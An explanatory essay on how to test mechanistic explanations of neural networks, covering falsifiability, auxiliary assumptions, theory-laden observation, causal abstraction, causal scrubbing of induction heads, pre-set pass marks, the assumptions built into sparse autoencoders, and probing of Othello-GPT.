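# Testing mechanistic explanations of AI systems: falsifiability and theory-laden observation

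## What a mechanistic explanation claims and what could refute it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, turn inputs into outputs. The field exists because developers design the training process but do not choose, and mostly do not know, the methods a trained network uses to write code or predict the shape of a protein. A mechanistic explanation of a specified behaviour is an account of which internal parts are involved, what each part computes and how the parts together cause the output.

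Mechanistic explanations have proved easier to produce than to verify. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. It also lists convincing explanations that later proved false. The difficulty is distinguishing an explanation supported by evidence from one that fits the data but that no result could refute.

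### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

Suppose a language model completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris" and "the capital of Italy is" with "Rome". Its behaviour on prompts of this form is the explanandum, the thing to be explained.

The model turns each word into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a series of layers that do arithmetic on them, and ends with a probability for every possible next word. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. The activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular prompt. The model uses the same weights for the France prompt and the Italy prompt but computes different activations, so something in that difference must explain why it answers "Paris" rather than "Rome".

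A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to give one activation. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For example, a head might carry information about "France" forward to the word "is", where the model has to produce its answer.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, here perhaps "the country is France". Some features seem to have a neuron to themselves, but a single neuron can also respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore often look for a feature as a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of many neurons' activations. According to the superposition hypothesis,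 networks represent more features than they have dimensions (roughly, more than a layer has neurons) by letting these directions overlap, which works as long as few features are active at once. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour.

A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier, to read a chosen property from a model's activations. If a probe can predict from the activations at "is" which country the prompt named, the information is present there. This does not show that the model uses the information, because a probe detects only correlation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to express activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The researcher does not have to choose a property in advance, but tries to interpret each direction after training.

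Other tools interfere with the computation. Ablation replaces a part's contribution with zero, an average or its value on another input, and the researcher checks whether the model still answers "Paris". In activation patching, the researcher runs the Italy prompt, copies the activations of one head, and pastes them into the same head during the France run. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that head carried something that decides between the two. Sharkey and colleagues use this pair of prompts to caution that patching can reveal only what differs between the runs. Both answers are cities, so the patch can't show what makes the model answer with a city at all.

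### Four conditions and two kinds of match

Suppose someone proposes that an attention head, A, copies the country's identity to the last word, and that a group of later neurons converts the country into its capital. This proposal is invented, but published ones have much the same form. What would make it a mechanistic explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation, including that it be model-level and ontic. A model-level explanation covers the network itself and excludes the software around it, such as the procedure that picks a word from the probabilities. In an ontic explanation, the entities named are real. Saying that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it gives a causal chain, but fails this condition because the aether does not exist.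 Similarly, if an explanation names a direction for "France", that direction must exist in the network's activations.

The explanation must also be causal-mechanistic, which means it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. A correlation is not enough (ice cream sales go up with shark attacks), nor is a purpose (the heart exists to pump blood) or a general law (the rod got longer because metals expand when heated). "The model has learned geography" may be true, but it also leaves out the causal steps. Finally, the explanation must be falsifiable, which *Evaluating Explanations*, the companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), describes as yielding testable predictions.

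Ayonrinde and Jaburi then distinguish two ways in which an explanation can match a model. Behavioural faithfulness is a match in outputs. A list of countries and capitals can match a network's answers for every country on the list without explaining how the network works. Explanatory faithfulness is a match in internal steps. For inputs from some distribution *D*, the explanation implies intermediate values *s*ᵢ at each layer *i*, and it is faithful to the extent that each *s*ᵢ is close to the model's actual activations *x*ᵢ. They concede that how close these must be depends on the purpose, since someone who wants to steer a model roughly can tolerate errors that would undermine a safety guarantee.

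Researchers must want more than faithfulness to internal steps, because every network already has a perfectly faithful explanation in the full arithmetic that leads from input *x* to output *y*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that this trace is even a formal proof that the network maps *x* to *y*. But the trace is almost useless, because it is a mass of numbers about one prompt and implies nothing about the next. A useful explanation compresses the trace into a claim that covers many prompts and could therefore be wrong.

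Researchers disagree most about the ontic condition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network that generalises contains a single ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to uncover. Borrowing from the philosophy of science, they argue that if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer and holds up under intervention, it would be a miracle for it to be badly wrong. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one, and the best division of a network may likewise depend on whether the aim is to control its outputs or to detect deception. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is also pragmatic, treating explanations as useful models for prediction, manipulation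 and control. The same disagreement now divides the whole field. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a split between an ambitious camp that hopes for a full explanatory theory and a pragmatic camp that mostly wants targeted interventions.

The split between realists and pragmatists matters less for testing than one might expect. A pragmatist who doesn't call a mechanism real must still predict what happens when someone patches head A. The no-miracles argument supports realism only when the predictions are new. If a researcher has adjusted an explanation until it fits the activations on hand, the fit is unsurprising even if the explanation is false.

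### What would count against an explanation

The demand for falsifiability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalled friends who admired Marx, Freud and Adler and saw confirmations of their theories everywhere, because the theories could fit whatever happened. Popper came to see this apparent strength as a weakness. A claim is falsifiable if a specified possible result would count against it. "The model draws on its knowledge of geography" fits the answer "Paris", but it would fit "Lyon" nearly as well, because the knowledge might be patchy. The claim about head A is falsifiable because it predicts that replacing the head's activations with those from the Italy run will change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome".

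A falsifiable explanation can have passed every check so far and still be overfitted, meaning that it matches the cases it was built from but fails on new ones. A researcher who had looked only at France, Italy and Spain could propose that the later neurons convert a country into its largest city, since Paris, Rome and Madrid are both the capitals and the largest cities of their countries. The proposal predicts "Sydney" for Australia, so an answer of "Canberra" would refute it. Claims about internal steps can be overfitted too. Head A may matter on the short prompts a researcher used but do nothing when the same question comes in a longer sentence.

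A failed prediction does not necessarily refute the explanation it was derived from. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem (1954) argued, in a passage quoted by the philosopher Gillies, that an experiment in physics can never condemn an isolated hypothesis, only a whole group of theories together. The other members of the group are auxiliary assumptions, which the researcher needs to derive the prediction. Duhem accepted that simple rules govern the comparison of theory with experiment in sciences that mathematical theory has not yet reached.

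In interpretability, as in physics, a prediction depends on more than the hypothesis being tested. To get from "head A carries the country" to "the patch will produce Rome", one must also assume that no other head carries a spare copy, that the pasted activations do not put the rest of the network into a state it never normally enters, and that the words of the two prompts line up position by position. If the model still answers "Paris", any of these assumptions could be wrong. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's position does not imply that one could always save a hypothesis by adjusting something elsewhere. A researcher who blames a spare copy has made a further claim about the network and can test it by looking for the other head.

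We have so far taken observation for granted, but Norwood Russell Hanson and Thomas Kuhn denied that we should. Hanson imagined Kepler and Tycho Brahe watching the same dawn. Tycho sees the sun rise, while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a stationary sun. *Theory-ladenness* (Votsis, 2018) quotes Kuhn as writing that an expert looking into a cloud chamber literally sees the tracks of electrons where others see droplets. An observation is theory-laden in this sense when its content depends on concepts and assumptions held by the observer or built into the instrument. If rival theorists see different things, observation cannot settle their disagreement.

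The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that beliefs largely don't affect perception, so a theory-neutral core of observation remains. Votsis adds that the psychological experiments cited for theory-ladenness tend to use ambiguous images and conditions that are rare outside the laboratory. Both replies defend the neutrality of visual perception, which is hardly the problem in interpretability, since no one disputes the activations on the screen. Theory affects the observations earlier, when an instrument reduces millions of activations to a list of named features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of the SAE, because using one commits the researcher in advance to features that are sparse and linear.

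### Complete access and lasting disagreement

Interpretability researchers have better data than scientists in most other fields. They can read every weight, record every activation exactly, repeat an experiment to the last digit and intervene anywhere in the network. It is therefore surprising that they still disagree about what even tiny networks do.

One such network learned to combine permutations. Its input is two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, and its output is the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had proposed that networks trained on this kind of task turn each rearrangement into a matrix and multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) instead explained the network as using blocks of rearrangements that mathematicians call cosets, such as the 24 that send one given object to one given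 place. A neuron's two inputs cancel when the combined rearrangement is in its block. Otherwise, the neuron raises the model's confidence in the answers outside the block. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the two accounts as apparently valid explanations of the same model that are inconsistent with each other.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) then raised objections to the coset account. Many settings of the network would make the inputs cancel where they should, but some of these would also make them nearly cancel where they should not, which would make the network perform badly. The account did not explain why the trained network had ended up with a good setting. It also left out the bias, a constant that the network adds to the sum, although the networks under study had one.

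The people in this dispute disagreed even though none of them had misread a number. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain how this is possible using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. A neural network's implementation is matrix multiplication, which is essentially fully understood. The dispute is about the algorithm, which can't be read directly from the weights.

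Olah and colleagues had already described the problem in Kuhn's terms in 2020. Kuhn called a field pre-paradigmatic when its members don't agree on what they are studying, which methods to use, or how to judge the results, and Olah and colleagues found his descriptions "eerily reminiscent" of interpretability. Some researchers wanted a benchmark to settle which methods were good, and others wanted studies with human users. Olah and colleagues proposed borrowing from natural science instead. Researchers would study a network as a biologist studies an organism, making falsifiable empirical claims about it. Robustly true statements about a whole network are very hard to make, so they started with circuits. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights, and for small enough circuits, checking that prediction becomes a matter of mathematics.

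Their best case is a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that they call curve detectors, each of which responds to curved edges in one orientation. Several of their checks could have failed. Straight lines and sharp corners should not make the neurons fire strongly, and they do not. If one slowly rotates an image that excites one detector, its response should fade as the detector for the next orientation becomes active, and it does. They also set all the weights of a small circuit by hand, following their account of curve detection, and got neurons that largely mimic the originals. This result seems the strongest evidence, since a muddled account would have been unlikely to produce a working detector. By itself, it shows only that the algorithm can detect curves. The claim that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm depends on their interpretation of the original weights, and they admit they do not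 understand the role of many small ones. They also could not rule out that some rare stimulus of another kind makes the neurons fire.

They acknowledged that this rigour limits the scope of their claims. A statement about a curve detector is much narrower than one about what a model will do, and they could only hope that, with enough effort, the larger statements would break down into smaller ones.

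Five years later Williams and colleagues reported that people still often call the field pre-paradigmatic. Sharkey and colleagues wrote that researchers had commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* cautions that even after researchers identify a circuit in a larger network, the evidence for its role in the task is still observational and correlational, so they should treat the proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly. Mechanistic work is more falsifiable than the heatmaps of earlier interpretability research, which often illustrated a model's behaviour without making a claim that could be refuted. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates the hypotheses of causal and mechanistic research as weakly to moderately falsifiable, but finds that many current interpretations still fall short.

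## Stating the claim so that it can fail

Interventions on a network often give untidy results. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes features that change several behaviours at once when a researcher intervenes on them, interventions that work on one input and fail on a similar one, and behaviours that several features seem to drive. A researcher who has not said beforehand what the intervention should do, and on which inputs, can read any of these results as support for their explanation.

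The statement "head A handles the country", about the attention head in the capital-city example, doesn't specify what result would show it to be false. A testable version is that, on prompts of the form "the capital of X is", for fifty listed countries whose capitals the model gets right, head A copies the identity of X to the last word, and neurons in later layers convert the country into its capital. If a researcher replaces head A's activations at the last word with those from the same prompt about another country, Y, the model will answer with the capital of Y. The claim is false if this happens for fewer than 90% of the pairs of countries.

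The longer version names the behaviour, the inputs, the parts, the operation of each part, the effect of an intervention and the result that would refute the claim. Leaving any of these out makes the claim harder to refute. Without the list of countries, a researcher could drop the ones that failed. Without the operation, an ablation that ruined the answers would seem to support the claim even if head A mattered for some other reason, such as signalling that the answer is a city. The 90% threshold is arbitrary, but a researcher who sets the threshold after seeing a result of 70% will probably set it lower.

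Even this version has a gap, because the patch tests only head A and would succeed however the later layers found the capital. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) therefore recommends making hypotheses about every component of a proposed mechanism and deriving predictions from them. It also asks how likely the method would be to reveal that the mechanism was absent if it were. For example, if the researcher patched every head in the layer at once, the model would answer "Rome" whichever of those heads carried the country, so the experiment could not expose a mistake about head A.

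### From intuition to a strong hypothesis

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the field had relied too heavily on methods that appeal to intuition, so some of its progress was illusory. One of their two cases is the saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. If such maps explain decisions, people who see them should get better at predicting what the network will do. They cite one experiment, on questions about images, in which the maps did not help people, and another in which they helped only weakly.

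Their other case is the single neuron with an appealing meaning. One group found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text, but when another group ablated it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos also trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to some categories of input much more than to others. The networks mostly managed without selectivity, and some performed better. Pictures of a neuron's ideal input can mislead too. If a neuron responds to random static, the method that generates the picture may produce a plain grey square instead.

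Leavitt and Morcos show what they want instead by stating one hypothesis at four levels of quality. The hypothesis is about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one property of the input, such as curves.

The very weak version is that selective neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function. No result could contradict this, because nobody can say what it would mean for them not to be the foundation. The weak version predicts that researchers will find selective neurons if selectivity is important. This could fail in principle, but some selective neurons might appear by chance, and the hypothesis does not specify how many would be more than chance could explain. The average version predicts that ablating selective neurons will lower the network's accuracy. This is a causal claim, and it specifies the experiment that would test it.

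The strong version of the hypothesis predicts the size of the effect and includes a rival hypothesis. Ablating curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on images of round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network instead relies on directions spread over many neurons, removing a curve direction should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons. Leavitt and Morcos say that this version also separates necessity from sufficiency. That seems overstated, because both experiments remove something, and they point out earlier that single-neuron ablation cannot test sufficiency.

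By these standards, a probe that finds the country in head A's activations supports only a weak hypothesis. The claim about patching is closer to a strong one, because it predicts a particular wrong answer. It would be stronger still if it were paired with a rival hypothesis, for instance that several heads contribute to the answer and only patching them together will change it.

### Causal abstraction

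Even a strong hypothesis, when written in ordinary English, leaves room to argue about which interventions it implies. Causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, reduces this ambiguity. The researcher writes the explanation as a small algorithm with named intermediate variables and adds an alignment map, which specifies the neurons or directions in the network that hold each variable and how to translate their activations into the variable's value.

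Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* gives an example that readers can work by hand. A network adds three numbers correctly. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S1, and then adds the third. The alignment map assigns S1 to a neuron called L3.

Suppose the base input is [1, 3, 5] and the source input is [4, 5, 6]. In the algorithm, S1 is 4 for the base and 9 for the source. Replacing the 4 with the 9 and finishing the base calculation gives 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher makes the same swap in the network by copying L3's activation from the source run into the base run, then checks whether the output is 14. Other hypotheses about L3 predict different outputs. If L3 did nothing, the output would stay at 9. If L3 held the complete sum, the output would be 15, and if it held the sum of the last two numbers, the output would be 1 +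 11 = 12.

One correct swap is only one piece of evidence, so researchers repeat it over many pairs of inputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. For one variable and *n* inputs,

IIA = (1/*n*²) × Σ [network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap],

where the sum runs over every base and source, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they do not.

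A network can answer every input correctly and still have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) below 100%. IIA measures how often the network's output matches the algorithm's when, in both, an intermediate value computed from a base input is replaced with the one computed from a source input. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network with four possible inputs and an algorithm with two intermediate variables. Each variable allows 4 × 4 = 16 swaps, for a total of 32. The network gives the wrong output after six of them, so its IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. Ordinary accuracy misses these failures because, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes, it is the special case of IIA in which base and source are always the same input.

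The alignment map is part of the claim and needs as much care as the algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends IIA from neurons to directions by first rotating the network's activations, and a computer can search for the rotation that scores best. This flexibility also gives the method more ways to reach a high score. If the map is unrestricted, a perfect IIA provably gives no information about the algorithm, so researchers should state in advance which maps they allow.

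### Causal scrubbing and the induction head

Causal scrubbing, a method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, also swaps activations between runs. Causal abstraction predicts how a swap will change the output, whereas causal scrubbing makes swaps that should leave the model's performance unchanged if the hypothesis is correct.

Suppose a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, part D checks whether either answer was yes, and part C does not matter. A's answer should be yes on both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the tester may replace A's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4). C's activation may come from any input.

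The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each part that supposedly matters, it picks a random input on which the hypothesis gives that part the same value, then does the same for the parts that feed into it. The other parts get their activations from a random input. The final run can therefore combine activations from dozens of inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the scrubbing has destroyed only irrelevant information, and the network should perform about as well as before.

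Redwood Research measures performance by the loss, the size of the model's prediction error, and compares it with a baseline:

recovered loss = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss).

A score of 100% means that scrubbing did not worsen the model's performance on average, and 0% means that the scrubbed model did no better than the baseline.

The group's best-known test concerned induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments such as "urs". If "Mr. Dursley" appears early in a text and the model later reaches "Mrs. Durs", an induction head finds the earlier "urs" and predicts that "ley" will follow. In the standard account, a first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position, so the activations at "ley" record that "urs" came before it. The induction head is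 in the second layer. It forms a query at the current token and a key at each earlier one, attends where query and key match, and copies a value from there.

*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* turns this account into three claims about a model with two layers of eight heads. The claims are that an induction head's query depends only on the current token, its key only on the previous-token head, and its value only on the token that the induction head copies. On text chosen so that induction would often help, the model's loss was 0.160. As a baseline, the researchers replaced the induction heads' outputs with values from unrelated text, which raised the loss to 0.213. When they tested the three claims together, the loss was about 0.194, a recovery of 35% of the difference.

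| Version of the hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average contribution of all first-layer heads at the current and previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets query and key depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed for query and key | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
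| Goes back to three tokens, but for the query treats three heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Scoring the claims separately showed that the account was weakest on the query, which depended on much more than the current token. Some first-layer heads attend to the current token and alter its representation in a regular way, and the induction heads rely on the result. The induction heads also seem to respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match earlier text, as "D" and "urs" do in the example. Three first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, a pattern the averages had obscured. None of this greatly surprised the people who knew the subject best. Some of the researchers behind the original induction-heads paper were roughly right when asked to guess the first score.

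The researchers preferred the last version to the one that scored 91% because it is more specific. A hypothesis that exempts everything from scrubbing scores 100% and explains nothing, so a score means little without stating how much the hypothesis rules out. Redwood Research found the same trade-off between specificity and score in a small model that checks whether brackets balance. Two pairs of claims scored 88% and 84%, but all the claims together scored 72%.

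It is hard to judge how good a score of 86% is, because the researchers had revised the hypothesis against the same kind of examples on which they scored it, and they had not said what score would be enough. One of the method's developers later wrote of such scores, in a comment on the original post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Even a high score would not show that the hypothesis was correct, because causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it can overlook parts of a network that inhibit the behaviour. The method is more useful for rejecting explanations, and its low scores were part of the reason Redwood Research gave up interpretability work a few months later.

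Both methods also judge an explanation mainly by the network's final output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) adds direct checks on the intermediate steps. Its four main axioms require that each component of the explanation match the corresponding component of the network, that the chain of components up to each point match as well, and that the network's output stay the same when either the explanation's component or its chain replaces the network's own. Each axiom must hold with probability at least 1 − ε, and the researcher estimates ε by counting violations on test inputs. Checking whole chains matters because small errors in individual components can add up.

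### Stating the assumptions too

To interpret any of these scores, a researcher needs auxiliary assumptions of the kind Duhem described. The relevant ones here are identification assumptions, a term Lin and Liu (2026) borrow from econometrics in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. These are the conditions under which the effect of an intervention singles out one mechanism as its cause. For activation patching, a researcher must assume, among other things, that the proposed circuit contains all the relevant pathways and that the patch does not activate a normally dormant parallel circuit.

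Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None had a full test of falsifiability, although three had a partial one. Five papers used a validation metric, such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation, in place of the missing assumptions, and three more partly did so. The other two mainly criticised such metrics.

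A single coder made these judgements, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the counts are weak evidence of how common the problem is. They then gave two coders a second sample of 30 papers. Again, neither coder found a dedicated section, but this adds almost no evidence because they read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. The coders also often disagreed. Their agreement beyond chance on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a metric, depending on how they resolved the disagreements.

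The argument for disclosing assumptions doesn't depend on these counts. Suppose the claim about head A assumes that no other head carries a spare copy of the country. If researchers state this assumption in advance, critics know what to look for, and it is harder for the researchers to bring it up only after the patch has failed.

### Pass marks fixed in advance

A numerical threshold turns "the explanation fits well" into a claim that a single measurement can refute. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four such thresholds before analysing a two-layer transformer (a small network of the type behind modern language models) trained to track nested brackets. The explanation was a specification of the network's algorithm. Its outputs had to differ from the network's by less than 0.0001 on a standard measure of the difference between probabilities, and its weights by less than 0.001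 in mean squared error. For patching and ablation separately, the effects it predicted had to correlate with the measured effects at above 0.99.

The outputs missed the threshold by a factor of 1.74, and McCann reported a near-miss instead of moving the threshold. To see how an inaccurate explanation would score, McCann also altered the network so that it confused neighbouring depths of nesting. The altered network's gap was 977 times the real network's in the same comparison.

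The other three marks were passes, but McCann acknowledges that these were nearly guaranteed. The specification was an annotated copy of the trained network, so its weights matched automatically. McCann first planned to predict the effects of interventions with a quick estimate, but in three of five trained networks the estimates tended to run opposite to the measurements. McCann replaced the estimate with a calculation that is mathematically equal to the effect it predicts, apart from rounding. Fixing a threshold in advance does little good if the researcher can still choose a prediction that is bound to meet it.

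The marks became real tests when McCann used the specification to predict the behaviour of four other networks trained separately on the same task. Three passed on outputs, but all four failed on weights, and the correlation between predicted and measured effects was only 0.52 to 0.69. Networks that gave nearly the same answers evidently depended on their parts to different degrees. This failure led McCann to investigate how their internal coordinates differed.

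Exploratory work needs no pass mark, because its purpose is to find a claim worth testing. A researcher still looking for the attention head that carries the country does not yet know what to measure or how large an effect to expect. Leavitt and Morcos accept that intuition is an indispensable first step and that an interpretability method may suggest a hypothesis for other methods to test. The exemption applies only while the researcher presents the result as a hypothesis. They cannot confirm it with the same examples that led them to it.

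Some recent studies report which tests they set in advance and how those tests came out. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which examines whether language models compute intermediate values, labels each analysis as pre-registered, post hoc with a rule written before the result, exploratory or pilot. One pre-registered gain of 6.4 percentage points fell short of the 8.25-point threshold, so the study reports it as unclear. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. It also lists results that would refute whole groups of predictions. Seven of these applied, and two occurred. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) fixed its decision rule before anyone looked at the measurements, and reported the reverse of the geometric effect it was designed to find.

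## What the instruments assume

A researcher who states every assumption behind a patching experiment can still overlook the assumptions built into the tools. Suppose the claim about head A is now more specific, that a particular direction in its output represents "France". Researchers usually find such a direction with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a probe, and each can find only certain kinds of structure. Choosing one of these tools therefore means assuming something about what features are like.

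### The two terms of the SAE objective

To rebuild a list of activations, *x*, an SAE first computes a strength for every entry in its dictionary. Researchers call the entries latents. They often call them features too, but that takes for granted that each entry matches something the network represents. For a dictionary of *m* latents, the SAE computes

*z* = σ(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *c* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

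and training makes this loss as small as possible over a large collection of activations:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|).

In the first line, σ is a simple function that sets many of the strengths to zero. In the second, each latent has a fixed direction *d*, and *c* is a constant. Training determines the directions, the constant and the weights *W* and *b*.

The assumption that features are linear enters through the first term of the loss, the reconstruction error. *x̂* is always a constant plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, so an SAE can reduce this error only by describing the activations in that form. A feature must be a direction, a stronger feature must be a longer step in the same direction, and features that occur together must add up.

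The second term encodes the assumption that features are sparse. It grows with the strength of each active latent, so training favours descriptions with few active latents, and λ sets its weight relative to accuracy. The penalty can change the answer even when the reconstruction is perfect. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. If the colour and shape directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the penalty falls from 2λ to about 1.41λ. The larger SAE therefore learns a "blue square" latent, although the network represents colour and shape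 separately.

The linear assumption may be wrong for some features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama model's activations for weekdays, colours, temperatures and ages lie along curves and curved surfaces. When they moved the activations gradually from the typical position for "Wednesday" to that for "Thursday", the model's outputs also changed gradually, so the curve seems to matter to the computation. An SAE can still reconstruct a curve well, either with a small group of latents that together span the space the curve lies in, or with many latents that each respond to a short stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two. A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that each feature is a single direction.

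### What each kind of SAE can find

SAEs also differ in the function σ. ReLU, the original choice, replaces negative values with zero. JumpReLU replaces values below a threshold with zero, using a threshold learned for each latent. TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, which makes the sparsity penalty unnecessary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that JumpReLU and TopK, because they discard small values, suit only features whose activations are rarely both small and important.

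In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out what else these choices imply about each latent's receptive field, the set of activations on which it is active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. This is a stronger requirement than having a direction. If one concept corresponds to middling values along a direction and another to large values, no single flat boundary isolates the middling values.

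With TopK, whether a latent is active depends on how it compares with the others, so its receptive field has a more flexible shape, made up of wedges that spread out from the origin. This suits concepts that lie at different angles. But *k* is the same for every input, so TopK also requires every concept to take up the same number of dimensions.

They tested these predictions on artificial data in which each concept was a cluster of points. In the first experiment, the clusters lay on a plane at different distances from the origin, and a straight line could separate each outer cluster from the rest, but not the inner ones. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 if the latent is active on all of a concept's points and no others. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached 1 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. The TopK SAE scored rather poorly on both.

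In the second experiment, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAE's error on a cluster fell below 20% of the cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded the cluster's dimension. The 6-dimensional cluster needed a *k* of 8. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stayed below 20% on nearly all the clusters because the number of latents they use can vary between inputs.

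Hindupur and colleagues also built SpaDE, an SAE without either weakness, in which a latent's activity depends on how close the input is to a learned example. SpaDE scored a perfect 1 on both the inner and outer clusters. It also had the cleanest latents for parts of speech in small transformers that learned an artificial grammar, and for classes of photographs in the vision model DINOv2. It scored 1 on a few of the photograph classes, such as petrol pumps and French horns.

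The experiments are convincing about what the older SAEs miss, but much less so about SpaDE's advantage, because SpaDE is suited to concepts that form separate clusters and Hindupur and colleagues mostly tested it on those. They acknowledge that they considered only concepts that exclude one another, and they don't claim that SpaDE is the best SAE for every purpose. An activation in a language model may have to represent a country, a language and a tone of voice at once.

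### Black and white, mine and yours

A probe rests on a further assumption, because the researcher has to choose the labels. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and a player who traps a line of the other's discs turns them over. The network received only lists of moves, with no rules or description of the board, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

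To test whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only compare weighted sums of the activations, was wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, little better than its 27% to 29% error on a copy of the network with random weights. A non-linear probe, a small two-layer network, reached an error of 1.7%, against about 25% on the random copy. They concluded that the network represented the board, but in a non-linear form.

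Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used different labels to probe the same trained network. They labelled each square as empty, "mine" (a disc of the player about to move) or "yours" (a disc of the opponent). With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. With black and white labels, their linear probe was correct on only about 75% of squares, and the non-linear probe on 98.7%.

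Both studies used the same network weights, so the network computed the same activations on any given game. It had a direction for "mine" and "yours" on each square. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move, and no weighted sum can express this condition. A linear probe for black and white can therefore learn which squares are empty but does no better than chance on the colours of the rest. Since about 53% of squares are empty, it should be right about 53 + 47/2 ≈ 76% of the time, close to what the linear probes achieved. The non-linear probe could itself compute the colour by combining "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it was.

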